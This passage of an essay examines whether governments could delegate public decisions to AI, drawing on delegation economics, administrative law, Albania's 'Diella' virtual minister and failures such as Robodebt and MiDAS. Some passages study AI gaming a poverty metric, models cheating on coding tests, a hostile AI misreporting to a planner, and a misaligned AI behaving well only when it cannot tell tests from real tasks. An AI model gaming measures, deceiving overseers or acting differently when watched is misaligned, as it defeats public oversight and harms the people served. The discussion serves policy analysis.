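Engin and colleagues give two reasons why this matters. People who will live with a decision in the future have not consented to it, and a decision that builds a particular system into public life can leave them unable to contest it or choose something else. Thomas Jefferson worried so much about binding later generations that in 1789 he proposed that every law and constitution expire after 19 years. Few people would go that far, since a constitution that voters can amend already gives each generation a way to change it.

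Some constitutional rules are permanent. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish its democratic principles. This restricts present voters to protect the power of future ones, whereas a vote for permanent AI rule would take that power away.

A referendum could authorise an AI to make some decisions for a few years, with another vote at the end. If later voters wanted to withdraw that authority, the earlier result would give the AI no right to refuse.

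## When delegation to unelected bodies is justified, and whether AI passes the same tests

Democracies already leave important decisions to people whom voters cannot remove. Central bankers set interest rates, regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold, and judges strike down laws. If the only objection to an AI decision-maker were that nobody elected it, it would apply equally to these officials.

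Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks the usual defence of unelected bodies, their expertise, is not enough. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts could publish their advice and let politicians decide. The same objection applies to the argument that an AI should decide because it has better judgement. Tucker thinks commitment is a better justification, because some policies work only if people trust a promise that politicians will later want to break.

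### Why a government might tie its own hands

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this problem can cause inflation. A textbook version, Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment*, is easy to put into numbers. Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation turns out as people expected. Firms and workers agree wages in advance, so if inflation is higher than they expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. The government dislikes both, and counts the cost as

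*cost = unemployment + 0.05 × inflation²*

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government allows | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.25 |
| 5% | 0% | 7.5% | 7.5 |

A government promises zero inflation. If people believe it, the government can then reduce the combined harm of inflation and unemployment from 5 to 3.75, on this example's scale, by letting inflation rise to 5%. People foresee this, so they expect 5% inflation from the start and ask for higher wages. Keeping the promise would now push unemployment up to 7.5%, so the government allows 5% inflation. The country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

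Greater intelligence would not help, because Kydland and Prescott assume that the government already knows what its policies will do and that everyone agrees on the goal. An AI that picked the best available policy each year would choose 5% inflation too. The same problem arises on a flood plain, where a government would prefer that nobody built. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses are up, the government will pay for dams to protect them.

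One solution is to give the decision to somebody who will keep the promise. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If she gives inflation ten times the weight the public gives it, 0.5 in the formula instead of 0.05, inflation settles at 0.5% and the public's loss is about 5.01. The public does better with a delegate who does not share its goals, which complicates the idea that an AI delegate should want exactly what its principals want.

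Central bank reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain drew extensively on this research, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). The Academy adds that evidence from many countries supports the prediction that independence lowers inflation without raising average unemployment. The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the argument loses its force when inflation is too low. Tucker answers that the commitment problem goes beyond keeping inflation down. He thinks, for example, that after 2008 people would not have trusted politicians to stimulate the economy without later using inflation to shrink the public debt.

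An AI could in principle stick to an announced policy very reliably. Its operators could publish the rule it follows, and it would not face elections. But people would believe the commitment only if ministers could not retrain the system whenever they wanted lower unemployment. The law would have to protect the system from ministers' interference, as it protects a central bank governor, and that protection would also make a faulty system harder to correct.

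### Which tasks suit people nobody elected

Many policies involve promises that politicians may break, so that risk alone would justify delegating most of government. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) offers a narrower test based on motives. In its model, politicians want to win elections, and officials want to look competent to future employers. Officials do better at tasks that depend more on technical ability than on effort, and at tasks where politicians are tempted to favour the short term. They also do better where a small group has a lot to gain, provided the law can prevent bribery. Politicians do better where the public's wishes change, or where a policy's losers need compensation, such as people whose land a new motorway crosses.

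Suppose a policy produces money to divide among three voters. A politician who needs two votes gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. An official does not need votes, so she may do better if somebody can write down a fair division for her to follow. Alesina and Tabellini think writing one down is difficult in a complex world. AI could weaken their point, because it might follow ten thousand pages of instructions covering each circumstance, which no official could.

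Politicians may not delegate the tasks they should. In the model, they keep redistribution, because it wins votes, and tasks that matter to organised interests, because keeping them brings in campaign money. They are more willing to delegate tasks that may fail, so that someone else takes the blame. Ministers may likewise be most willing to give AI the decisions they most fear being blamed for, whether or not AI makes those decisions well.

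Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, sets three conditions for putting a decision out of politicians' reach:

- The public has broadly settled on the purpose.
- Politicians cannot credibly commit to that purpose themselves.
- The delegate will not have to make big choices about distribution or basic values.

Tucker also sets rules for how to delegate. The legislature should debate the objective in public and make it clear enough for people to monitor. A committee should make the decisions, with one vote per member. It should publish the principles it will follow, and interfere with people's freedoms no more than its purpose requires. If an emergency calls for using its powers in a way nobody had considered, it should consult elected politicians first.

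The table applies the main tests to three decisions that a government might give to an AI.

| Test | Setting interest rates | Allocating a poverty budget | Deciding on war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public agrees on the purpose | Yes, low and stable inflation | People agree on the aim, but not on who should come first | No, and opinion can change overnight |
| Politicians struggle to keep their promises | Yes | Partly, since they may move money to marginal seats | Sometimes, as with a threat meant to deter an enemy |
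| No big choices about distribution or values | Mostly | No, unless parliament has already made them | No |
| People can check results against a clear objective | Yes, within a few years | Yes, if parliament fixes the measure | Rarely |
| Technical skill matters more than bargaining | Yes | Yes for finding poor families, no for settling who loses | No |

Setting interest rates, which central bankers already do, passes most of these tests. An AI would have difficulty with the requirement for a committee. Tucker wants several members with one vote each because this disperses power, and because open disagreement helps the public follow the argument. Five copies of one model would probably vote alike. Models from five different companies would be better, though they may have learned much the same things from similar data. The gain from using an AI is also smaller than it seems, because a country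 with an independent central bank has already dealt with much of its commitment problem. The AI's main advantage would be expertise, and the committee could get that by asking the AI for advice.

Only part of a poverty budget passes the tests for delegation. Choosing between the sixty villagers just below the poverty line and the forty far below it is a decision about distribution, which Tucker would leave to elected politicians. Once parliament has set the line, the total budget and how much priority the poorest get, finding the families is technical work. Delegating it could also stop a minister from moving money to marginal seats before an election.

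Decisions about war fail nearly every test for delegation. Alesina and Tabellini use foreign policy as an example of a task for politicians, because American preferences changed so much after 11 September 2001. One argument for delegation is commitment, since an enemy may take an automatic threat of retaliation more seriously than a president's word. But a threat that nobody can withdraw is extremely dangerous if the system misreads a radar signal. A machine that shoots down missiles heading for a city is easier to justify, because people have already decided to defend the city and may have only seconds to do it.

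### A worked example of a limited mandate

Even when a task is suitable for delegation, someone must still decide how much freedom to give the delegate. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the right tax rise is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 percentage point, and the loss is the square of the difference between the rise the decision-maker picks and the right one.

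| Who decides | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A government that does not know the right rise and picks 0.5 | 1/12 | 0.083 |
| A delegate that knows the right rise but always adds 0.1 | 0.1² | 0.010 |
| The same delegate, with a 5% chance that it adds 1.5 instead | 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 2.25 | 0.122 |
| The same delegate with the same risk, allowed to choose only between 0 and 1 | 0.95 × 0.0093 + 0.05 × 0.333 | 0.026 |

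Without a limit, delegation does worse than the government's guess, even though the delegate is very likely to be excellent. With the limit, the badly biased delegate always picks 1, which is wrong but much less harmful than 2 or 2.5. The limit does not worsen the results when the delegate is only slightly biased, because it stops mistakes near the top of the range.

The limit also makes delegation safer for a government that is unsure how large the risk is. Delegation stays worthwhile until the chance of the large bias exceeds about 23%, compared with about 3% without the limit. Tightening the limit to 0.8 reduces the expected loss further, to about 0.018, though the government loses some accuracy when the right rise is above 0.8.

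Limits of this kind are most valuable when failures are rare and severe. They work only if the government knows roughly what range of values is reasonable and can enforce the limits. Writing a limit for a tax rate is easy, but writing one for "any law that would benefit the country" is very hard.

Economists have often studied delegation on the assumption that the principal knows how biased the delegate is. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that the principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice when the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. This counts against Tucker's view that expert advice would be enough, because a minister who suspects her adviser's motives will discount the advice and may lose useful information. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse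 off, except when the conflict is extreme. Because an AI's bias may be hidden, a government has to plan for the extreme case, which gives it a stronger reason to keep the veto.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when people should delegate to an AI if they are uncertain about both its values and its accuracy. Letting it make any decision that arises would be justified only if it were almost perfectly aligned with them. Delegating particular kinds of decision can be worthwhile despite significant misalignment, if the AI is accurate enough. The paper also considers the AI's reach, meaning the options and problems it encounters. An AI might be able to manipulate people in ways a minister cannot, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations that she would never have started. It could therefore handle all her usual problems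 better than she does and still leave the country worse off.

A government can limit the number of cases as well as the range of choices. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine a planner who knows what share of patients need a treatment but not which ones. The planner asks an AI, which may be helpful or hostile, who they are. Suppose 40% need the treatment. A hostile AI could report that they all belong to a group containing 60% of patients, so that two-thirds of the group need it. This matches the known 40%, so the planner can't detect the lie and treats the whole group, though perhaps nobody in it needs treatment.

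If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI can single out only 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The restriction also limits the good a helpful AI can do. It protects patients less when about half need treatment, because a hostile AI could then get the other 99% treated instead. A benefits office could apply the same idea by at first letting a system decide only a small, unusual class of claims.

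### Lessons from administrative law

American legislatures and courts have long supervised agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. Caputo draws on this experience to suggest how people could supervise AI that helps govern other AI, such as AI that sets the thresholds at which a company must test a new model for dangers. The lessons also apply to other kinds of policy. They concern giving reasons for decisions, public comment and review, as well as the clear and limited mandates described earlier.

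A court can check how an agency reasoned even if it cannot judge the science. In 1983 the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to drop a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The justices did not need to know which device saved more lives to reject the decision, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. A court could check in the same way whether an AI had considered an obvious alternative to flooding a valley.

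American agencies must also defend a decision on the grounds they had when they made it, and cannot substitute better ones later. This rule would be hard to enforce with AI, because a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Caputo thinks research into the internal workings of AI models could eventually make people more sure of an AI's reasons than they are of an official's. Until then, a court would have to give a model's explanations less weight than Caputo hopes.

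Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, which can contain facts the agency lacks. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rule on smoked fish, partly because the agency had not answered an objection that the required heat would make whitefish unsellable. An AI could answer every comment, but lobbyists could also use AI to write comments in very large numbers.

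Courts should defer to agencies more in some cases than in others. Under a 1984 ruling called *Chevron*, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in 2024, and Caputo reads the decision as a judgement that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight. Courts may still give an agency's view more weight if it is thorough, consistent and well reasoned. Tucker proposes light review for the technical decisions of a well-designed agency, and closer review where basic rights are at stake. Under this approach, a judge would consider only whether an interest rate set by an AI was unreasonable, but would examine much more closely a system that took children away from their parents.

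### Present legal limits on automated decisions

European law already restricts automated public decisions, mostly those about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government can therefore automate benefit decisions by passing a law that permits this and protects the people affected.

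German law is stricter about decisions that require judgement. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automatic decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for assessment. A computer can be allowed to calculate a fee from a fixed table, but not to decide by itself whether a family's hardship deserves an exception. This restriction fits the view that software can apply the public's rules but should not make new ones. However, it excludes many decisions in which an advanced AI would be most useful. A legislature could also get round it with a rule such as "pay everyone with a score below 0.3", which leaves no discretion in the individual case even though whoever designed the score exercised a great deal of it.

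The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. An authority that uses one must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and power. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

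These laws cover the delegation of a whole policy in much less detail. Setting an interest rate is not a decision about an individual, and central banking is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military purposes. Of the three decisions in the table above, the law is therefore most detailed on the poverty budget, where officials can often correct a mistake about a family, and least detailed on war. Many constitutions fill some of the gap by specifying who may send the country to war.

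### Where the comparison with officials breaks down

Most ways of controlling officials depend on the officials having something they value and could lose, such as income, standing or time. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a bargain between officials and the state. An official puts her oath of office above her own convictions. In return, she gets a secure job and carries little personal blame as long as she follows the rules. If she breaks them, she may lose her job or go to prison.

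An AI has no career, takes no oath and owns nothing that a court could seize. This matters for both the law and the theories above. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard to impress future employers, and Tucker expects central bankers to keep their promises because their reputations depend on it. An AI might be just as reliable, but only because of its training and whoever controls it. The good record of independent central banks is therefore weak evidence that an independent AI would behave well.

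Schmitz and Bryson also see value in the differences between officials. Some are strict and others lenient, and a few will question an improper order or report it. Replacing many officials with one system could remove this variety and make it easier for an extreme government to carry out its programme. The state could also come to depend on a supplier that might go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use that dependence to blackmail it.

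But people can examine an AI in ways they could never examine an official. Before giving it any power, a government could run copies of it through ten thousand simulated financial crises. Officials could also change one fact in a case to see whether the decision changed, and store the exact version that made a disputed decision so that a court could test it. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which a possibly misaligned AI does not know whether a task is real or a test. If its memory is imperfect and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either eventually reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. This result depends on tests that the AI cannot recognise.

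Copying a model also spreads its mistakes. A flaw in a widely used model can affect every office in the country on the same day, whereas a careless caseworker misjudges only her own files.

Schmitz and Bryson would treat AI as part of an institution's machinery and keep all responsibility with people. They want clear human lines of accountability, staff who can verify that the system works correctly, and a bureaucracy that keeps its legitimacy and its ability to look after the long term. If an AI recommended interest rates, a named governor would still answer to parliament for them. She would need the power to reject the recommendation and enough understanding to know when to do so.

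## What happened when governments handed decisions to software

Albania already has a politician who formally answers for an AI system. In September 2025 President Bajram Begaj issued decrees that appointed the prime minister, Edi Rama, and his cabinet, and made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence called Diella. Diella had much less real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, than a program used in Michigan twelve years earlier, even though Diella's title suggested that Albania had delegated more to AI than any other country. An unemployment office in Michigan had let the program accuse people of fraud without any official looking at the case.

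### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. By September, the government had counted 972,000 interactions with it and 36,000 documents bearing its digital stamp, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Rama then gave it the much larger job of handling the tenders in which companies compete for government contracts. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", Vox News' *DW* (2025) reports.

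By the spring of 2026 the government had not yet built the AI system meant to do this. At a press conference covered in the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had raised no objection, and construction could begin. Under the plan, the system would collect bidders' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that no official could tamper with them. It would also research the market, help draft tender specifications, calculate the maximum price, evaluate the bids and monitor the contracts. Anyone with an objection could have the whole process reviewed by hand.

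Rama wants to remove people from a very high percentage of the procurement process, but he has said that the relevant committees will always make the final decision, according to Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement*. The committees may have little left to decide if software drafts the requirements and scores the bids. A common way to rig a tender is to write a requirement that only one company can meet. Having software draft the requirements would block a corrupt official who used to write them, but it would give a similar opportunity to whoever configures the software.

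In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a paper for the civil-society group European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) finds no evidence that AI will reduce corruption in tenders. Parliament amended the procurement law in 2024 to allow AI at several stages, but did not specify who would monitor the system or who would be liable for its mistakes. Brojka also warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour the companies that won them corruptly. As Brojka understands it, the state IT agency, AKSHI, will buy a separate system for procurement, so the software that handles tenders may not be Diella.

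Rama can point out that only 23.5% of Albanian contracts attract a single bidder, compared with an average of 32.3% in the European Union. If this reflects less corruption, the credit belongs to earlier reforms, because Albania achieved it before it had the AI system.

### The corruption cases

Albania has a corruption problem. Brojka cites a count of 30 former senior officials prosecuted for corruption and 10 convicted. Two of the best-known cases since Diella's appointment concern tenders, and by November 2026 the press had reported charges but no convictions in either.

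One case involves Belinda Balluku, who was deputy prime minister and infrastructure minister when Diella joined the government. European Western Balkans' *Indicted Deputy PM Belinda Balluku dismissed by Rama* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse her of favouring particular bidders for public works, including the €190 million Llogara tunnel. She denies the accusations. The special anti-corruption court suspended her from office, and the Constitutional Court left the suspension in force, according to Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026). Rama dismissed her on 26 February 2026.

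The other case concerns AKSHI, which ran the e-Albania assistant. Prosecutors accuse its former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy of rigging tenders as members of a criminal group. They also accuse two men, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* reports that prosecutors have seized assets worth €40 million from five people.

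If the allegation about appeals is true, it shows that a system that only compares bids can do little about some kinds of corruption. Its records would show that a company had dropped its complaint, but not that somebody had threatened the owner. The 2024 amendments allow software to freeze a tender when a company complains and unfreeze it once the complaint is resolved, so the tender could restart automatically after a gang forced a rival to withdraw its complaint.

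### The actor's lawsuit

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an actor at Albania's National Theatre. She had agreed to lend them to the e-Albania assistant but says nobody asked her about using them for a minister. In February 2026 she sued the government and asked the court to suspend Diella until it decided the case (Tirana Times, *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use*, 2026). The government's media agency called the lawsuit meaningless.

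The Administrative Court in Tirana refused actress Anila Bisha's request to suspend Diella. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that the court also rejected her claim for €1 million in damages, but Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* reports that it refused only the temporary suspension and had yet to decide the main claim. Bisha, who had become the public face of a government in which she had no role, said that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too.

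### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama duties that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

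Most of the decision concerns what the court was allowed to review. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court can review only general rules in this kind of case, and the judges held that the disputed passages applied to one person, the prime minister. The deputies also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

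The deputies also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister. The court replied that nothing in the decrees made Diella a member of the cabinet. It described Diella as an AI platform used as a tool for processing data in tenders, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply.

The court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the conditions the court set for public bodies that use AI. They need a clear legal basis, human oversight and safeguards against bias, and they must be able to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. The official or body to which the law gives the power always remains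 responsible.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided whether the arrangement was constitutional. In their view it was unconstitutional, because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was not only a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rules.

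Rama won the case, but the court never ruled the AI minister's appointment constitutional, according to ATV's *Пропао покушај разрјешења албанске АИ министарке*. The decrees survived largely because they gave Diella no legal powers for the court to take away.

The judgment protects formal authority better than real authority. A procurement committee cannot lawfully hand its power to software, but it could formally keep that power and still approve everything the planned system recommends. The court's demand for human oversight might forbid this, but a later case would have to establish how closely the committee must review each recommendation.

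### AI that drafts laws and regulations

Letting software draft a law can also give the software authority, even when the same legislators still vote on it. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the bill without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed ChatGPT's role only after the bill had become law.

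ChatGPT added a provision that Rosário had not asked for, which gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter and excused the owner from water charges if it missed the deadline. That is a policy choice with a cost to the city, and it came from a language model. The councillors could have rejected the bill, but they didn't know that they were the first people other than Rosário to consider the idea. Some might have read the bill more carefully if they had known.

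The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services. AI would then track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. He also announced that an AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

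Under this plan, the rulers keep the formal power to make law. No elected parliament can block a bill, since the country's Federal National Council is largely advisory and the rulers can enact laws over its objections. Fewer independent people would therefore review an AI draft than in most democracies. If the data showed that a law was hurting migrant workers, for example, the rulers would decide whether that was a reason to amend it.

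The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's AI model, Gemini. Officials wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in about 30 days. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department had already used AI on an aviation rule it had not yet published. According to ProPublica, the department's chief lawyer told colleagues that rules only needed to be good enough.

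This attitude is worrying in a department that regulates aircraft and pipelines, but most drafts still have to go through public comment and may face a court challenge. Those steps often take longer than writing the draft, so a quick draft may save less time than officials hope. It may even lose time if a court finds the department can't explain why the rule contains a particular number.

By late 2026 neither government appeared to have published a comparison of rules drafted with and without AI. In a fairly simple comparison, independent lawyers could mark both kinds of draft for errors without knowing which was which, and count the changes officials made before approving them. If officials changed almost nothing in the AI drafts, either the AI drafted very well or nobody was reading closely.

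### Three failures of automated administration

The best-documented harm comes from much simpler software that handled individual cases. The Dutch tax authority used a program to help decide which families' childcare benefits to check. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts supposedly owed by people who had claimed social security. Michigan's MiDAS system judged whether unemployed people had committed fraud.

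| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Scored applications for risk and selected some for checking | Calculated debts, often without an official checking them | Found people guilty of fraud and set penalties, often with no official involved |
| Who could override it | Officials, who decided each case | Officials, but the recipient had to supply the evidence | The agency, if the claimant appealed in time |
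| Scale | Nearly 70,000 parents applied for redress, and the authorities accepted well over 30,000 as victims | About 433,000 people received unlawful demands for A$1.76 billion | 40,195 findings of fraud by software alone |
| Error rate | No reliable overall figure | No reliable overall figure, but debts based only on averaged income had no legal basis | 85% for software alone |
| How long it lasted | More than a decade for the repayment rule | About four years | Almost two years |

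Robodebt's central mistake was easy to spot. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures, so the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing. She would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

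Officials had previously treated a mismatch like this as a reason to investigate, and looked into about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated scheme handled about 20,000 a week. Many people paid because they assumed the government must be correct, and the state collected roughly A$750 million it had no right to.

MiDAS ran without routine human review from October 2013 to August 2015. It could make a similar mistake by spreading an employer's quarterly wage figures over the weeks in the quarter. It also sent people an online questionnaire and could treat a failure to answer within ten days as a sign of fraud. Many never saw the questions because the system put them in an account they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

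Michigan later reviewed these findings. Of the 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone, 85% did not involve fraud. In another 22,589 cases, where an official had played some part, 44% of the findings were wrong. That makes about 34,000 false findings of fraud from software alone and about 10,000 with human involvement. Findings were therefore still often wrong when officials took part. The error rate was lower in those cases, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference does not measure exactly how much the officials helped.

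In the Netherlands, people made the final decisions, and they applied a harsh rule. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority could demand back all €9,000 of a mother's benefits for the year if she could not prove that she had paid €300 of her own share, and some families lost their homes.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority scored childcare benefit applications with a self-learning program that treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked high-risk applications were not told why the program had selected those applications. The rule requiring families to repay benefits did not come from the program, but the program made some families more likely than others to be harmed by it.

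### Software, rules and officials

More accurate software would have prevented many of the errors in Michigan. Under state law, fraud required an intention to deceive, and a missed questionnaire is very weak evidence of that, so the test the designers built into MiDAS was a poor one. The agency was also at fault, because it let the system impose severe penalties without first checking a sample of its decisions by hand. Checking a few hundred cases would have been enough to reveal an error rate of 85%.

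The software had a much smaller part in Robodebt, where it carried out the calculation officials had asked for. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averaged income in this way would require a change in the law. The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that it was neither fair nor legal, and that officials had misled others about the legal problem. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts of this kind. The department did not challenge those rulings at the level where decisions are published, so they did little for other people with such debts. The department stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. Refunds followed in 2020, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

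The Dutch affair was mainly a failure of the law and of the officials and judges who upheld it. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax authority read it in the harshest way, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. In 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, told her superiors that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and many parents were still waiting for full compensation years later.

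These cases suggest that bad policy does not always come from a lack of knowledge. In Australia and the Netherlands, somebody inside the government had already identified the problem and told the people in charge. A far more intelligent system with the same instructions could have sent out the same demands. It would have helped only if it had refused to continue or had drawn attention to the illegality in a way that officials could not ignore.

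Correction was slow partly because the victims had to contest the decisions themselves. Each saw only their own letter, and many were poor and had no lawyer. The government could see the whole pattern, but it had included the money it expected to recover in its budget. In Michigan, the state's supreme court did not establish until 2022 that claimants could sue for damages. They then settled for US$20 million.

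Automation also changed what happened when nobody acted. When an official had to start an investigation, a case that officials neglected usually went no further. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, a person who did not understand the letter or never opened it could end up with a debt.

### Automatic decisions that helped people

Failures of automated systems lead to court cases and public inquiries, while few people write about a benefit that arrives on time, so automated government looks worse than it is. Togo's Novissi programme, for example, used a model with a high error rate, but it paid people whom officials could not otherwise have found.

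Louisiana used a simpler form of automation to give children health insurance. Many children in the state qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but their parents had not applied. The state had already confirmed that many of these families had low incomes before giving them food assistance. In early 2010 it compared its food assistance and Medicaid records, enrolled more than 10,000 children in the first month and posted insurance cards to their homes. Parents accepted the insurance by using the card.

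The state later required parents to tick a box on the food-assistance form first, and monthly enrolment fell by more than half. Some of the children who dropped out may have had other insurance or parents who did not want the coverage, so the fall is not an exact measure of need, but it suggests that a single question on a form can keep many families from getting help.

Until April 2023, people in Michigan who were eligible to have old convictions removed from their public record had to apply to a court. The law professors J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of those eligible had succeeded within five years. The state then began to clear qualifying convictions automatically, and more than a million people had at least one removed at the start.

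Neither programme needed advanced AI. In both, legislators had already decided who qualified, and the software applied their rule to records that the state had collected for closely related purposes. Robodebt also applied a simple calculation to official records, but it relied on annual income, which does not show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. It also matters who is harmed by an error. If Louisiana enrolled a child whose parents earned slightly too much, the state paid for some unnecessary insurance, whereas a claimant whose wages MiDAS misread could lose a tax refund and spend years trying to get it back.

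## Whether an AI with public authority could be trusted to serve the public

The programs behind MiDAS and Robodebt were simple enough that anyone who read their rules could have found the fault. An advanced AI system in charge of a welfare budget could fail in ways much harder to see. It might pursue something other than the goal in its mandate. Outsiders might learn how to get the answers they want from it. Or its owner might use it for the owner's benefit, and the public would lose even though the system did exactly as instructed. Guarding against one of these dangers can increase another, since an AI that obeys reliably is also more useful to someone who gives it bad orders.

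### Improving the statistic instead of people's lives

An AI could improve the results of a poverty survey more than it improves people's lives, as Rost warned. Suppose a ministry judges the system by the share of people living on less than $3 a day, as measured by a household survey. At the end of June each year, surveyors ask each family what it consumed that month. Raising one person from $2.50 a day to $3 costs $182.50 for the whole year, but only $15 for June. With $1,825,000, the system can lift 10,000 people out of poverty for a year or about 122,000 for a month. The June plan reduces measured poverty about twelve times as much, even though every family answers the survey truthfully.

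In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. A more capable AI can make this problem worse because it searches through more options. Suppose policies that really help poor people cut measured poverty by up to 5 percentage points, but one policy in every 1,000 exploits a flaw in the survey and cuts it by 10 points while helping hardly anyone. A ministry that compares ten policies has about a 1% chance of including one of these. A system that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because it scores best.

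Developers see the same thing in programming, where passing tests is only a proxy for writing software that works. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* notes that models in Anthropic's research learned to cheat on coding tasks.

The ministry could hold the survey at random times of year, which would defeat the June plan but not a different one. Keeping some measures out of the system's instructions and training would probably work better. If family consumption rises but an independent health agency finds that poor children weigh no more than before, officials have a reason to investigate. This check works only while the system cannot predict what the agency will measure.

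### Passing tests and holding power

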